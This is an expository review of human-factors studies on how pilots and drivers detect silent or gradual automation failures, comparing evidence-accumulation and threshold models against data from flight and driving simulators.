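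Because the filter keeps correcting its estimate towards the readings, the estimate absorbs part of any lasting failure. Gai and Curry (1975) therefore described this stage in *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* as a high-pass filter, which lets fast changes through and weakens slow ones. In Gai's laboratory task, the estimate absorbed only part of a constant failure, which left a constant shift in the residuals for the second stage to add up.

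The second stage is a version of a sequential test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each observation, the observer compares how likely the residuals so far would be if the system had failed with how likely they would be if it were working. If the two likelihoods are too close to decide, the observer takes another reading. If the acceptable rates of misses and false alarms are both 5%, the observer reports a failure under Wald's rule when the residuals are 19 times as likely if the system has failed as if it is working.

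If the residuals follow a bell curve, the observer only has to subtract half the shift they are looking for from each residual and keep a running total of the results. A failure that shifts the residuals by less than this constant lowers the total on average, so the observer will report it only if random noise happens to raise the total enough.

Wald's test assumes that the system is either working or failed for the whole test, whereas a supervisor is waiting for it to change. After an hour of normal running, the total would be so far below zero that a new failure would take a long time to bring it back up. Gai therefore reset the total to zero whenever it became negative, an idea he took from earlier work by Chien. Resetting causes more false alarms, so he raised the bound. He also kept separate totals for upward and downward failures.

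Gai had first tested whether people respond when the momentary residual reaches a threshold. He looked at the residual one reaction time before each response and found nothing special about its value. He then tested accumulation directly. Two graduate students watched a bar move randomly up and down on a screen. In every trial its average position shifted up or down, and they pressed one of two buttons to show the direction. The shifts were almost immediate and came in four sizes, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 6.

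If the students added up residuals, the size of the shift multiplied by the detection time should be roughly constant. One student took 20.9 seconds on average to detect the smallest shift and 4.2 seconds to detect the largest. The other took 17.0 and 3.1 seconds. The product of size and time did not differ reliably between the four sizes for either student.

In another session the average position drifted at a steady speed, again with four speeds in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 6. Accumulation predicts that speed multiplied by the square of the detection time stays constant, and Gai again found no reliable differences. His averages also show how far the bar had drifted by the time of the report. For the first student, with the slowest drift set to 1 in the last two columns, they give:

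| Relative speed | Mean detection time | Relative deviation at that time | Predicted by accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 s | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.8 s | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.3 s | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A fixed threshold on its own would give 1.0 in every row of the third column. With a constant delay of about 3.9 seconds, it could match the slowest and fastest detection times, but it would predict 8.1 and 6.0 seconds for the two in between, both too early. That delay would also be very long for pressing a button. A moving baseline fits even worse, because this student reported the slower drifts at smaller deviations. The other student's results follow almost the same pattern.

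This strongly suggests that these two people added up evidence over periods of about ten seconds. They had good reason to be patient, because they knew that every trial contained a failure, and each failure began between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds into the trial. A supervisor who expects no failure may not add up evidence at all.

When Gai limited each trial to ten seconds, the first student's average detection time for the smallest shift fell from 20.9 to 4.4 seconds. Gai attributed this to the students accepting a higher risk of false alarms as the end of the trial approached, which lowers the bound. But no failure began before 3.5 seconds, so no recorded detection time could exceed 6.5 seconds. Part of the fall may come from the time limit cutting off slow responses.

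### Two people watching an automatic landing

Gai then moved to a simulated Boeing 707 cockpit, where participants watched the last five minutes of a fully automatic approach. In 90% of the runs, either the airspeed indicator or the glide slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its descent path, developed a false reading of one of four sizes. The participants pressed a button when they detected a failure and then wrote down which instrument had failed. Gai and Curry published the work in a journal as *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing* (1977). According to the thesis, only one of the two participants had flown real aircraft, as an Air Force pilot, and the other had a lot of practice in the simulator, although Gawron describes both as pilots.

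In the first set of runs, the false reading appeared almost immediately. One participant detected the smallest airspeed error after 20.8 seconds on average and the largest after 6.3 seconds. For the glide slope, the averages were 16.4 and 6.0 seconds. The other participant also detected larger errors faster on both instruments. The model's predictions were close to most of the averages.

In the second set, the errors developed with a time constant of 20 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. The first participant's average rose to 62.4 seconds for the smallest airspeed error and 20.2 seconds for the largest. The disturbances to the aircraft also varied more slowly in this set, so onset speed was not the only change.

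The experiment tests the idea that the size of a failure matters better than it tests the model. Each participant made 48 approaches in the first set, with only about five failures for each combination of instrument and size. Gai chose the model's parameters by trial and error, and changed one of them, the size of failure that the observer is looking for, to fit the second set. Participants also knew which two instruments might fail. The results therefore show only that the model can describe two alert people who expect a failure on nearly every approach.

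### Braking after a silent cruise-control failure

Research on driving later returned to accumulation models, using looming, the growth of the image of the car ahead, as the evidence. The size of that image divided by its rate of growth gives an estimate of the time to collision. The models use the inverse of this estimate, which increases as a collision gets closer.

Svärd and colleagues (2017), in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control*, proposed that drivers brake after accumulating noisy evidence, and not when looming crosses a threshold. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, extended this model to adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. In their model the driver's total E changes according to

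dE/dt = kε − m + noise

and the driver brakes when E reaches 1. Here ε is the difference between the looming that the driver sees and the looming that the driver expected. The gain k sets how strongly this difference counts, and m stands for all the other evidence for and against braking.

Under ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, the driver expects no looming, so any looming counts as evidence. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues suggested two ways adaptive cruise control might slow the driver's response. Drivers may expect the looming that would occur if the system were braking properly, so only looming beyond that counts. Alternatively, monitoring the system may lower their arousal, which the model represents as a smaller k.

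To test these ideas, 49 people followed a white van in a moving-base simulator at 100 km/h, 2.5 seconds behind it. They drove first with ordinary cruise control and then with the adaptive system. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system silently failed to respond the third and sixth times. In those two events the van slowed at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 metres per second squared, depending on the participant's group.

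Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than under ordinary cruise control, and in both drives they braked sooner when the van slowed harder. They also braked faster at the second failure than at the first. Everyone drove with ordinary cruise control first, so practice and tiredness may have contributed to the difference between the systems.

Before the experiment, the researchers set the model's parameters from five earlier simulator studies. Its predicted reaction times were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long, so they refitted it to the drives with ordinary cruise control. The version based on expected looming then predicted the average braking times after adaptive failures without further adjustment, which counts in its favour. The reduced-gain version needed a new value of k, 1.6 instead of 4.8.

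It is still unclear which of the two versions is correct. The reduced-gain version did better by 6 points on the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters, largely because it better matched the wide spread of individual braking times. But it also predicted that the delay caused by automation would shrink clearly as the van braked harder. The observed delay tended to shrink, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Both mechanisms could also operate at once.

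Afterwards, more of the drivers said that they had recognised the failure because the car did not handle the situation as they expected (27 of 49) than because it got too close to the van (12). Another 9 had noticed no failure, but the analysis includes braking times for all 49, so these drivers had evidently responded to the van without realising that the automation had failed. Braking time therefore measures when a driver sees the danger, which may not be when the driver detects the failure.

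The experiment does not rule out a fixed threshold either. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues also considered an older model by Seppelt and Lee, in which the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. In this scenario, that rule gives a braking time of about 5.4 seconds when the van slows at 3 metres per second squared and 4.6 seconds when it slows at 4. Its predictions were very similar to those of the original reduced-gain model. Both kinds of model predict faster braking in more urgent situations, so telling them apart requires a wider range of onset speeds, or failures that stop growing.

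Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, noted that nobody had yet applied evidence accumulation to silent steering failures, though their own data on these failures are broadly consistent with it. Evidence accumulation is still used to model driving more generally. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026) includes it in a single model of how drivers avoid three kinds of collision.

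### Looking only some of the time

A supervisor usually has more than one thing to watch, so a failure may begin while they are looking elsewhere. Suppose a supervisor glances at a display every 20 seconds and would instantly recognise any fault it showed. They will miss a fault that lasts 5 seconds three times in four, however large it is, because it will begin and end between glances. They will notice a permanent fault after 10 seconds on average.

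Irregular glances are worse than regular ones. If glances come at random moments but still average one every 20 seconds, the supervisor misses the 5-second fault 78% of the time, and a permanent fault goes unnoticed for 20 seconds on average. This happens because a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap between glances than in a short one.

Glancing also hides the effect of onset speed. A person with a threshold of 1.5 who watches continuously notices a 2-second drift to a peak of 3 after 1 second and a 10-second drift to the same peak after 5 seconds. A person who glances every 20 seconds notices them after 11 and 15 seconds on average. The slower drift then takes only about a third longer to notice, instead of five times as long. An experimenter who doesn't record where people look could wrongly conclude that onset speed hardly matters to perception.

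If evidence fades between glances, small failures become much harder to notice. In the leaky accumulator used earlier, someone who watches continuously eventually notices any lasting deviation above 1.5. If they look for only one second in every 20, almost all the evidence from one glance is gone by the next, and the smallest deviation they can notice rises to about 6.7. If the accumulated evidence doesn't fade while they look away, they take longer to notice small failures but still notice them eventually.

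Gai cites earlier research in which observers concentrated on the most important instruments and used the rest to verify what they saw. He expected a pilot to spend about 90% of the time during an automatic landing on the glide slope, airspeed and localizer (which shows whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway). His model represents divided attention as extra noise on each instrument, inversely proportional to the share of time the pilot gives it. An instrument with 10% of the pilot's time is therefore four times as noisy as one with 40%. This is mathematically convenient, but it leaves out the periods when the pilot isn't looking at an instrument, during which a short fault could come and go unseen.

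Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme on transport safety, analysed recordings of everyday driving and found that drivers' decisions depended critically on how far from the road ahead they had last looked. Its looming models also described drivers' responses better than a fixed reaction time did.

Expectation affects where people look as well as how they interpret what they see. A supervisor who expects a failure on one instrument will check it more often, and one who trusts a system may check it less. If the gap between glances grows from 20 seconds to a minute, the chance of missing a 5-second fault rises from 75% to 92%, even if the supervisor recognises the fault just as well when they look.

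## Are larger failures noticed sooner and more often?

All four models above predict that if two failures take the same time to develop, people will notice the larger one sooner. Gai and Curry's participants detected larger instrument errors faster. Other experiments mostly agree, as long as "larger" refers to what a person can see. Even when an autopilot stops working altogether, there may be nothing to see for several seconds.

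### When the controls change under the operator's hand

Miller and Elkind (1967), in *The Adaptive Response of the Human Controller to Sudden Changes*, tested people on a manual compensatory tracking task, in which the display shows only the error and the person tries to keep it at zero. The control set how fast the error changed. During the task, the experimenters changed the gain, which is how much speed a given movement of the control produces, or reversed the polarity, so that moving the control right did what moving it left had done before.

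Changes in a control's gain or polarity produce errors of very different sizes. Suppose the person normally corrects an error e at a rate of de/dt = −2e, with time in seconds. An error of 1 mm then shrinks to 0.14 mm in one second. If the gain halves, the error is 0.37 mm after a second, and the control merely feels sluggish. If the polarity reverses, the same corrections enlarge the error to 7.4 mm in that time. A large increase in gain also causes big errors, because human corrections arrive a little late and each one overshoots.

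According to Gawron, Miller reported in 1965 that people quickly detected gain increases and reversals, which he attributed to the large errors that followed if they did not. In the 1967 experiments, however, detection times varied widely, especially for those two kinds of change. The equation suggests a possible reason. A reversal multiplies the existing error, so it has little visible effect while that error is close to zero. If a person notices an error when it reaches 10 mm, a reversal becomes noticeable after 1.2 seconds when the initial error is 1 mm, but after 2.3 seconds when it is 0.1 mm.

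Miller and Elkind modelled detection by applying signal detection theory to the difference between the system's behaviour and what the person expected, which is similar to the residuals in Gai's later model. Their participants were controlling the system, though, so they could tell that their corrections were not working. A supervisor who is only watching lacks that cue. The changes that caused the largest errors also caused the fastest-growing ones, so these results cannot separate the effects of size and speed.

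### A dead autopilot and a moving one

In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) tested 18 pilots supervising an autopilot in a Boeing 707 simulator with frosted windows. The pilots averaged about 16,800 flying hours, and each made 39 recorded approaches. Each met 24 autopilot failures, all in pitch or roll and below 450 feet. In 12 of them, called passive failures, the autopilot stopped responding to its inputs in that axis. In the other 12, called softovers, it also moved the controls when it should not have. The pilot had to call out the failed axis and disconnect it, and a failure the pilot did not notice within 30 seconds counted as a miss.

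The 39 and 5 misses that Gawron reports combine three conditions, and in two of these a caution light came on. Only the approaches without a warning show how well the pilots detected silent failures:

| | Passive failure | Softover |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, all conditions | 39 of 216 (18%) | 5 of 216 (2%) |
| Missed, no warning | 21 of 72 (29%) | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| Mean latency, no warning | 15.68 s | 7.15 s |
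| Height used before the response, no warning | 146 ft | 68 ft |
| Sideways displacement in roll failures, no warning | 30 ft | 15 ft |

If the mean latencies leave out the misses, counting each miss as 30 seconds raises them to about 20 and 8 seconds.

The study's summary gives the softover rate as 0.25 degrees per second, but the roll failures developed faster. The control wheel kept turning at 1 degree per second, and each degree of wheel added about 0.3 degrees per second to the roll rate, so the roll accelerated. Pilots responded after about 8 seconds on average, when the bank had changed by 8.8 degrees. At a steady 0.25 degrees per second, it would have changed by only about 2 degrees. The low miss rate for softovers is therefore weak evidence that pilots are good at catching slow drifts.

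It is hard to tell what size of deviation the pilots responded to. In roll, they responded to passive failures when the bank had changed by only 3.2 degrees, far less than in the softovers. But by then the aircraft was twice as far off to the side as in the softovers, and its heading error had grown by 0.7 degrees instead of 0.2. Part of the extra bank in the softovers built up while the pilot was calling out the failure and reaching for the switch. In pitch, the aircraft's attitude had changed by only about 0.6 degrees, which Vreuls and colleagues thought was too little to have alerted anyone.

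When the researchers asked the pilots which cue they had noticed first, the pilots named deviation from the approach path in 40% of their answers and, in 25%, the commands on the flight director, an instrument that shows how to steer. The researchers concluded that pilots probably combine the size of several errors with how fast each is growing, and that the combination differs between pilots.

The two kinds of failure also differ in more than size, because a softover moves the column or wheel in front of the pilot, which is itself a cue. The experiment shows that pilots notice a failure that causes movement more readily than one that doesn't, but not how detection improves as the movement gets larger. Gai and Curry's study is better evidence of that because it tested four sizes of instrument error, although only two people took part.

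The instrument failures in the same study also suggest that movement is easy to notice. In one type, the artificial horizon shifted by 3 to 6 degrees and then behaved erratically, with no warning flag. Pilots missed 13 of these 162 failures, compared with 13 to 17 of 162 in each of the three groups of failures that did raise a flag on an instrument. These counts again include approaches with a caution light.

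As the researchers pointed out, all the pilots must soon have realised that every approach would contain a failure. Without a warning, the pilots still missed 29% of the autopilots that had stopped working.

### Why no movement can be more dangerous

If nobody responds, a softover is worse than a dead autopilot. The pilots took an average of 15.68 seconds to respond to a dead autopilot. If the bank in the roll softovers had kept growing with the square of time, it would have passed 30 degrees by then. But a softover is easier to notice, so pilots rarely take that long to respond to one.

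After a passive autopilot failure, the approach appears to continue normally and the aircraft keeps descending. Most of the 146 feet in the table was ordinary descent along the approach path, so the small height remaining is a greater danger than the height used. If the autopilot fails at 200 feet and the pilot takes the average time to respond, the aircraft will be at about 54 feet after a passive failure and about 132 feet after a softover.

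Nothing is correcting the aircraft's course while a passive autopilot failure goes unnoticed, and a second failure can increase the danger. On 13 approaches, the pilot had still not noticed a passive failure when a display for the same axis failed at least 20 seconds later. The experiment's rules required the pilot to abandon the approach, but all 13 approaches continued to a landing. Some of the pilots had responded correctly to the display failure but still believed that the autopilot was flying the aircraft.

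Vreuls and colleagues argued that a missing control action is much harder to notice than an abnormal one. The pilot can notice an abnormal action just by seeing it, but has to know that an action was due at that moment to notice that it is missing.

The clearest example came at 50 feet, where the autopilot should have begun the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent before touchdown. On 54 approaches it did not, and the only cue was an indicator light that stayed off. The pilots missed the failure 37 times (69%). The aircraft touched down at an average of 464 feet per minute, above the study's limit of 360 for a successful landing. However, at the normal rate of descent the pilots had only about five seconds before touchdown, so this miss rate is not comparable with those for failures they had 30 seconds to find.

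### Does it matter how much harm a failure would do?

The failures in these experiments differed in what the pilots could see, but failures that look the same can also differ in how much harm they would cause.

According to signal detection theory, higher stakes should affect how readily people report a failure, even if they are no better at telling failures from normal operation. Suppose half of all episodes contain a failure and the supervisor's d′ is 2.12, as in the first example. If a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, the criterion that minimises total harm is c = 0. The supervisor then reports 86% of failures and raises false alarms in 14% of normal episodes. If a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion is −ln 3 ÷ 2.12, or about −0.52. The supervisor then reports 94% of failures but raises false alarms in 29% of normal episodes.

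Higher stakes could also lead people to look more often at the instruments that would show the most dangerous failures, which would actually improve detection. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to show the same failure on the same display, change only the consequences, and record both false alarms and eye movements.

One result from Vreuls and colleagues comes close to such a comparison. The pitch softovers pushed the nose up and down equally often, but a nose-down failure is more dangerous than a nose-up one near the ground. When the pilots responded, the nose appeared to be 1.32 degrees higher on average than when the failure began. The researchers thought this was probably because pilots were more sensitive to a nose-down movement and limited it.

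The averaging method could also explain this result. They ignored the sign of the pitch angle, which was normally about 2 degrees nose-up, so a swing from 2 degrees up to 2 degrees down counted as no change. If every failure had moved the nose by 3.3 degrees, half of them up and half down, the average would still have been 1.32 degrees. Vertical speed, whose sign they kept, shows no clear nose-up tendency in these failures. The result is therefore poor evidence that pilots notice dangerous failures sooner.

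### Rating an AI that misses people near railway tracks

Consequences do affect how people judge errors they have already seen. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Beside each image was a copy with red highlights on everyone an AI had supposedly detected. The researcher had placed these highlights by hand. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. An instruction video told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

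In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI had highlighted everybody, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain view. The position of the missed person had an even larger effect. When the missed person was hard to see, the average ranged from 36 for someone on the tracks close to the train to 82 for someone far away and off the tracks.

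That comparison mixes danger with visibility, since people further away are smaller in the image. Among misses of people in plain view, which make a fairer comparison, ratings averaged about 45 if the person was in the train's path and 64 to 67 if not, and distance made no significant difference. Danger seems to have lowered the ratings by about 20 points, despite the instructions. The scenes also differed in other ways, so position may not account for the whole difference.

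These numbers are ratings of the AI and do not show whether people notice dangerous misses sooner or more often. Two-thirds of the sequences in the first experiment contained a miss, and participants mentioned a miss in 63% of their written explanations, so they apparently noticed nearly all of them. Testing whether danger improves detection requires errors that people sometimes overlook.

The ratings suggest how consequences could affect the number of reports. A supervisor who notices a harmless error may decide it isn't worth reporting, and an experimenter who counts only reports will then record a miss.

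*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) studied trust instead. Its 364 participants took the role of a military operator or a social media moderator and watched an AI classify 14 images. For most of them, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. An earlier group of 117 people had judged which of these mistakes were severe. The severity of the mistake and its position in the sequence both affected participants' trust in the classifier. The people who judged severity may have responded to how absurd a mistake looked as well as to its potential harm, so the trust ratings do not isolate the effect of consequences either.

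## Are failures that build up slowly missed, or only noticed later?

In simulators, people usually notice a slow failure eventually, but they take longer than they would with a fast one. How much the delay matters depends on what the failure does in the meantime. A driver whose car drifts slowly towards the edge of its lane has plenty of time to correct it, but a pilot whose autopilot is compensating for accumulating ice may notice nothing until the aircraft stalls.

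### Autopilots that fail at different speeds

*Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) reported two experiments for the FAA. Beringer had presented the first at a conference in 1996. Both used a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a light aircraft, without motion. The researchers told the pilots that the study was about how people use autopilots in routine flying. Each pilot flew for a little over an hour and met four malfunctions, 13 to 15 minutes apart.

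In the first experiment, which had 29 pilots, three of the malfunctions moved the aircraft at a known speed:

| Failure | Onset speed | Pilots who disconnected at once | Their mean time | Mean time of pilots who flew against the autopilot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded roll | 6 degrees per second | 18 | 5.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Soft roll | 1 degree per second | 16 | 11.7 s | 37.5 s |
| Soft pitch | 0.2 degrees per second | 12 | 17.7 s | 46.2 s |

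Pilots took longer to respond to slower failures, but not in proportion to the difference in speed. Among those who disconnected the autopilot at once, responses to the slower roll took twice as long as responses to a roll six times faster. If the roll rates were constant, the aircraft would have banked about 35 degrees by the time pilots responded to the fast roll, and 12 degrees by the time they responded to the slow one. The slow failure was therefore further from causing trouble when pilots responded, even though they responded later.

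These two averages cannot show how the pilots noticed the failures. If the pilots added up evidence over time, they should take √6, or about 2.4, times as long to notice the slow roll as the fast one, which is close to the observed ratio. But a fixed threshold of 7 degrees followed by a delay of 4.7 seconds fits both averages exactly. The pitch failure does not help decide between these explanations, because pilots may notice smaller changes in pitch than in roll.

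The times in the last column of the table include both noticing the failure and deciding to disconnect the autopilot. These pilots were already steering against the autopilot by hand when they disconnected it, so they had noticed something well before the recorded time. In interviews, seven pilots said their strategy depended on the malfunction, for example flying through a mild failure but disconnecting at once for a severe one. Beringer and Harris also suggested that some pilots let a fault continue so they can describe it to a mechanic, which may reduce the repair bill. Part of the extra delay with slow failures probably comes from pilots who had seen the problem and chose to wait.

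The averages also leave out some of the slowest cases. One pilot took 194 seconds over the soft roll failure. Three pilots never diagnosed the soft pitch failure and flew by hand with the autopilot still engaged. Like the drivers who braked in time without realising that their adaptive cruise control had failed, these three pilots corrected what the aircraft was doing, but an experimenter who asked whether they had detected the failure would have to record a miss.

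Gawron's review gives a range of 21.2 to 85.1 seconds for the soft pitch failure, which makes the detection of slow failures look worse than it was. In the original table, those two figures are the slowest times in the two groups of pilots who experienced the soft roll failure.

### A slow failure with a false horizon

The second experiment included faster and better-hidden failures. It had 24 pilots, some of whom had taken part in the first. The fastest failure was the runaway servo motor described earlier, which rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second. Pilots took between 1.09 and 4.88 seconds to first respond to it, with a mean of 3.2 seconds.

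In the slow failure, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banked or level, drifted until it showed a right bank of 25 to 30 degrees in level flight. The autopilot followed the false reading and banked the aircraft to the left. Pilots took 12.7 to 263 seconds to make a first diagnosis, with a mean of 49 seconds and a median of 35.

The range for the runaway motor is the time to the first response, but the range for the attitude indicator is the time pilots took to understand the problem. They had levelled the wings after 22 seconds on average, so most had noticed the bank long before they knew its cause. The 22 seconds includes the time spent levelling the wings, so it is an upper estimate of the average time to notice, but it is still about seven times the 3.2 seconds for the runaway motor.

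The slow failure also led to the larger deviation. The average maximum bank was 48 degrees with the drifting indicator and 38 degrees with the runaway motor. A person who adds up evidence over time should respond to a slower drift at a smaller deviation, so at first sight this result fits the idea that the pilot's sense of what is normal shifts as the aircraft banks.

A simpler explanation is that the pilots were looking at a false reading. The same experiment included another soft pitch failure, just as slow at 0.2 degrees per second, but with the attitude indicator still working. Pilots took 16.6 seconds on average to respond, and one took 73.7 seconds, yet the average maximum change in pitch was only about 2 degrees.

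The bank of 48 degrees also exceeds the indicator's final error of 25 to 30 degrees, so something else must have increased the bank, perhaps corrections the pilots made while looking at the false horizon. They could see a faint real horizon outside, between two layers of cloud. Inside cloud, they would have had to compare instruments to discover the error.

All of these pilots reacted, but FAA flight-test staff told Beringer and Harris about approval tests in which pilots had not noticed a test malfunction until somebody pointed it out, sometimes after the aircraft had passed the permitted limits. The FAA did not approve those autopilots. The staff's accounts do not include how often pilots missed a malfunction or how slowly the malfunctions developed.

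In another failure in the second experiment, a motor that adjusts the pitch trim, which sets the attitude the aircraft holds when nobody pushes or pulls the controls, ran uncontrolled in the nose-down direction. The autopilot hid the fault at first by holding the nose up, but the failure then grew quickly. Half of the pilots acted within about 6 seconds, but they took 36 seconds on average to pull a circuit breaker, which was the only complete remedy. In 13 of the 24 flights, the researchers had to freeze the simulator because the aircraft was about to hit the ground or had exceeded its maximum speed. Most of these pilots had noticed that something was wrong but had too little time left to work out the remedy.

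### When the autopilot compensates for the fault

*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2025) tested whether an autopilot delays the detection of problems that grow gradually. Twenty airline pilots flew a twin-engine Piper Seneca in a motion simulator. Each met two problems, once on autopilot and once flying by hand, mixed with other flights that had a different fault or none. The researchers told them the study was about the realism of the simulation and asked them to say aloud anything unusual they noticed. Detection time ran from the start of the problem to the pilot's first remark about it.

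In one problem, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice gradually made the elevator less effective, so the nose tended to rise. The autopilot countered this by moving the control column forward. After 92 seconds, the column could go no further and the aircraft began to stall.

| | Mean detection time | Range | Noticed only as the stall began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure, autopilot | 20.4 s | 9–39 s | – |
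| Engine failure, by hand | 20.8 s | 8–42 s | – |
| Icing, autopilot | 77.7 s | 52–95 s | 8 of 20 |
| Icing, by hand | 69.8 s | 37–92 s | 2 of 20 |

Every pilot eventually noticed every problem, so there were no misses without a time limit. If failing to notice the icing before the stall began counts as a miss, pilots on autopilot missed it 8 times out of 20. With so few pilots, the true proportion could be anywhere between about 20% and 60%.

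The icing took about 50% longer than the engine failure to develop fully, but pilots using the autopilot took nearly four times as long to notice it. The engine failure showed on a gauge, and 13 of the 20 pilots using the autopilot noticed it because the manifold pressure had dropped. The engine took a minute to lose its power, but the manifold pressure reading fell to its lowest value in about 14 seconds. A fault can therefore develop at a quite different speed from the change that a person sees.

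No instrument showed the icing directly. With the autopilot on, 12 pilots noticed it because the control column was moving, and the other 8 noticed it when the nose rose and the aircraft began to stall. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives a median detection time of 69 seconds for pilots who rested their hands on the column and 92 seconds for those who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may just have been more careful. But they plausibly felt a movement that the others would have had to see.

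Pilots flying by hand noticed the icing problem only 8 seconds sooner than pilots on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). The stall may have hidden part of the difference, because at about 92 seconds it alerted every pilot who was still unaware, and four times as many of these pilots were on autopilot as were flying by hand. If the ice had taken three minutes to cause a stall, they would probably have taken longer to notice the problem, making the difference larger.

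Two pilots who were flying by hand also failed to notice the icing until the stall began. Van den Eijkel and colleagues thought these pilots had been unknowingly correcting the rising nose by pushing the column or trimming a little at a time. If so, the pilots got used to each small correction. Some other pilots tested their impression by letting go of the column to see what the aircraft would do.

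This is the most direct sign in these studies that a person's sense of what is normal can shift as a failure slowly builds up. It is weak evidence, though, because it depends on the researchers' interpretation of two cases. The pilots may instead have noticed the repeated trimming and thought it too minor to mention.

The thesis describes two flights on which an autopilot hid a growing problem. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet. The crew noticed the engine failure but left on the autopilot, which steered against the resulting roll while the airspeed fell. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. In 2021 one thrust lever of a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 moved back on its own after take-off. The aircraft began to roll slowly to the left, and the crew did not notice until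 an alert sounded. By then the autopilot had turned the controls fully to the right. The crew apparently took this to mean that the aircraft was banking right, and the pilot steered further left. The aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

### Drifting out of a lane

The flight studies compare a few very different failures, whereas Mole and colleagues used one kind of steering failure and varied how quickly it would take the car off the road. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car on a bend at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph). Between 5 and 9 seconds into each 15-second trial, a constant steering bias began to make the car turn slightly too much or too little for the bend. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

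The researchers described each failure by T, the time the car would take to cross the edge of its lane if nobody acted. T ranged from 2.23 to 19.5 seconds across 28 different failures. Drivers met four of these failures repeatedly and the rest less often, so that they could not easily learn what was coming. Each driver completed 192 trials, half of them with an additional mental task.

Without that task, the average margin, or time left before the car would have crossed the edge, was

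margin at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36T

with all times in seconds. Since the driver has used up the rest of T, the average latency is

latency = T − (0.33 + 0.36T) = 0.64T − 0.33

Each extra second of T added 0.36 seconds to the margin, because drivers took 0.64 seconds longer to respond. The increase would have been zero if drivers had always waited until the same margin remained, and a full second if they had always taken the same time to respond.

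For a fast failure with T = 2, just below the shortest time tested, and a slow one with T = 8, the formulas give:

| | T = 2 s | T = 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover after | 0.95 s | 4.8 s |
| Margin left | 1.05 s | 3.2 s |
| Distance moved towards the edge | 23% | 36% |
| Error in heading, with the fast failure set to 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The driver took five times as long to respond to the slow failure and still had three times the margin.

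The last two rows are approximate and assume that the car starts in the middle of the lane, pointing along it. A constant steering bias then makes the heading error grow steadily and the distance from the middle grow with the square of time. When drivers took over, the heading error was smaller in the slow failure than in the fast one, but the car had moved further towards the edge.

Mole and colleagues thought their results could mean that drivers accumulate evidence, because drivers responded to gradual failures at a smaller error, judged by the time left. But whether the error is smaller depends on the measure. Heading error summed over time is also proportional to the distance the car has moved sideways. A driver who accumulates heading error up to a fixed bound would therefore take over at the same moment as one with a fixed threshold for distance, so the experiment cannot distinguish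 between the two.

### Late takeovers and trials that ended too soon

Individual takeovers varied widely around these averages, and more so for slow failures. One driver's margins in repeated trials had a standard deviation of about 8% of T, or roughly 0.2 seconds when T is 2 and 0.6 seconds when T is 8. About 61% of the variability in the model's predictions came from the same person responding differently from trial to trial, and about 35% came from differences between people. Using a test to select the quickest drivers would therefore not remove most of the variability.

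Drivers took over before the failure began in only 2.5% of trials, so few of the takeovers after a failure can have been coincidences. They took over in 85.6% of the remaining trials. The other 14.4% ended after 15 seconds without a takeover, but these were not misses. If a failure with T = 19.5 starts 6 seconds into the trial, only 9 seconds are left, and the formula predicts a takeover after about 12. Mole and colleagues therefore treated the takeover latencies in these trials as censored.

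No car reached the edge of the lane before its driver took over, but on nine trials the car still left the road after the takeover. The researchers therefore counted any margin under 0.5 seconds as unsafe when they used their model to predict other drivers' takeovers. The model predicted an unsafe takeover in 1.3% of failures with T = 2 and in about 0.5% of those with T above 4.

In half of the trials, drivers also listened for particular letters in a stream of spoken letters. This reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds, whatever the value of T, and probably made responses about 10% more variable. The reduction matters when little time is left. The predicted rate of unsafe takeovers rose from 1.3% to 4.4% at T = 2, and to about 1.5% in gradual failures. Drivers doing the letter task also turned the wheel about 12% less in their first correction, even after the researchers allowed for how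 close the car was to the edge.

These predictions are probably optimistic, because the drivers met a failure in every 15-second trial, on a road without traffic and with little else to look at. The simulator lacked motion and engine noise, which could have helped them, but this probably doesn't offset those advantages. Mole and colleagues cited an estimate that drivers take about one second longer to respond to a first, unpredictable takeover request than to later ones. If a first silent failure adds the same delay, the model predicts that the car would leave the lane in over 75% of failures on two typical British bends, where T would be 1.6 and 2.7 seconds if the car stopped turning. With T = 8 seconds, the extra second would reduce the average margin from 3.2 to 2.2 seconds, which is still comfortable.

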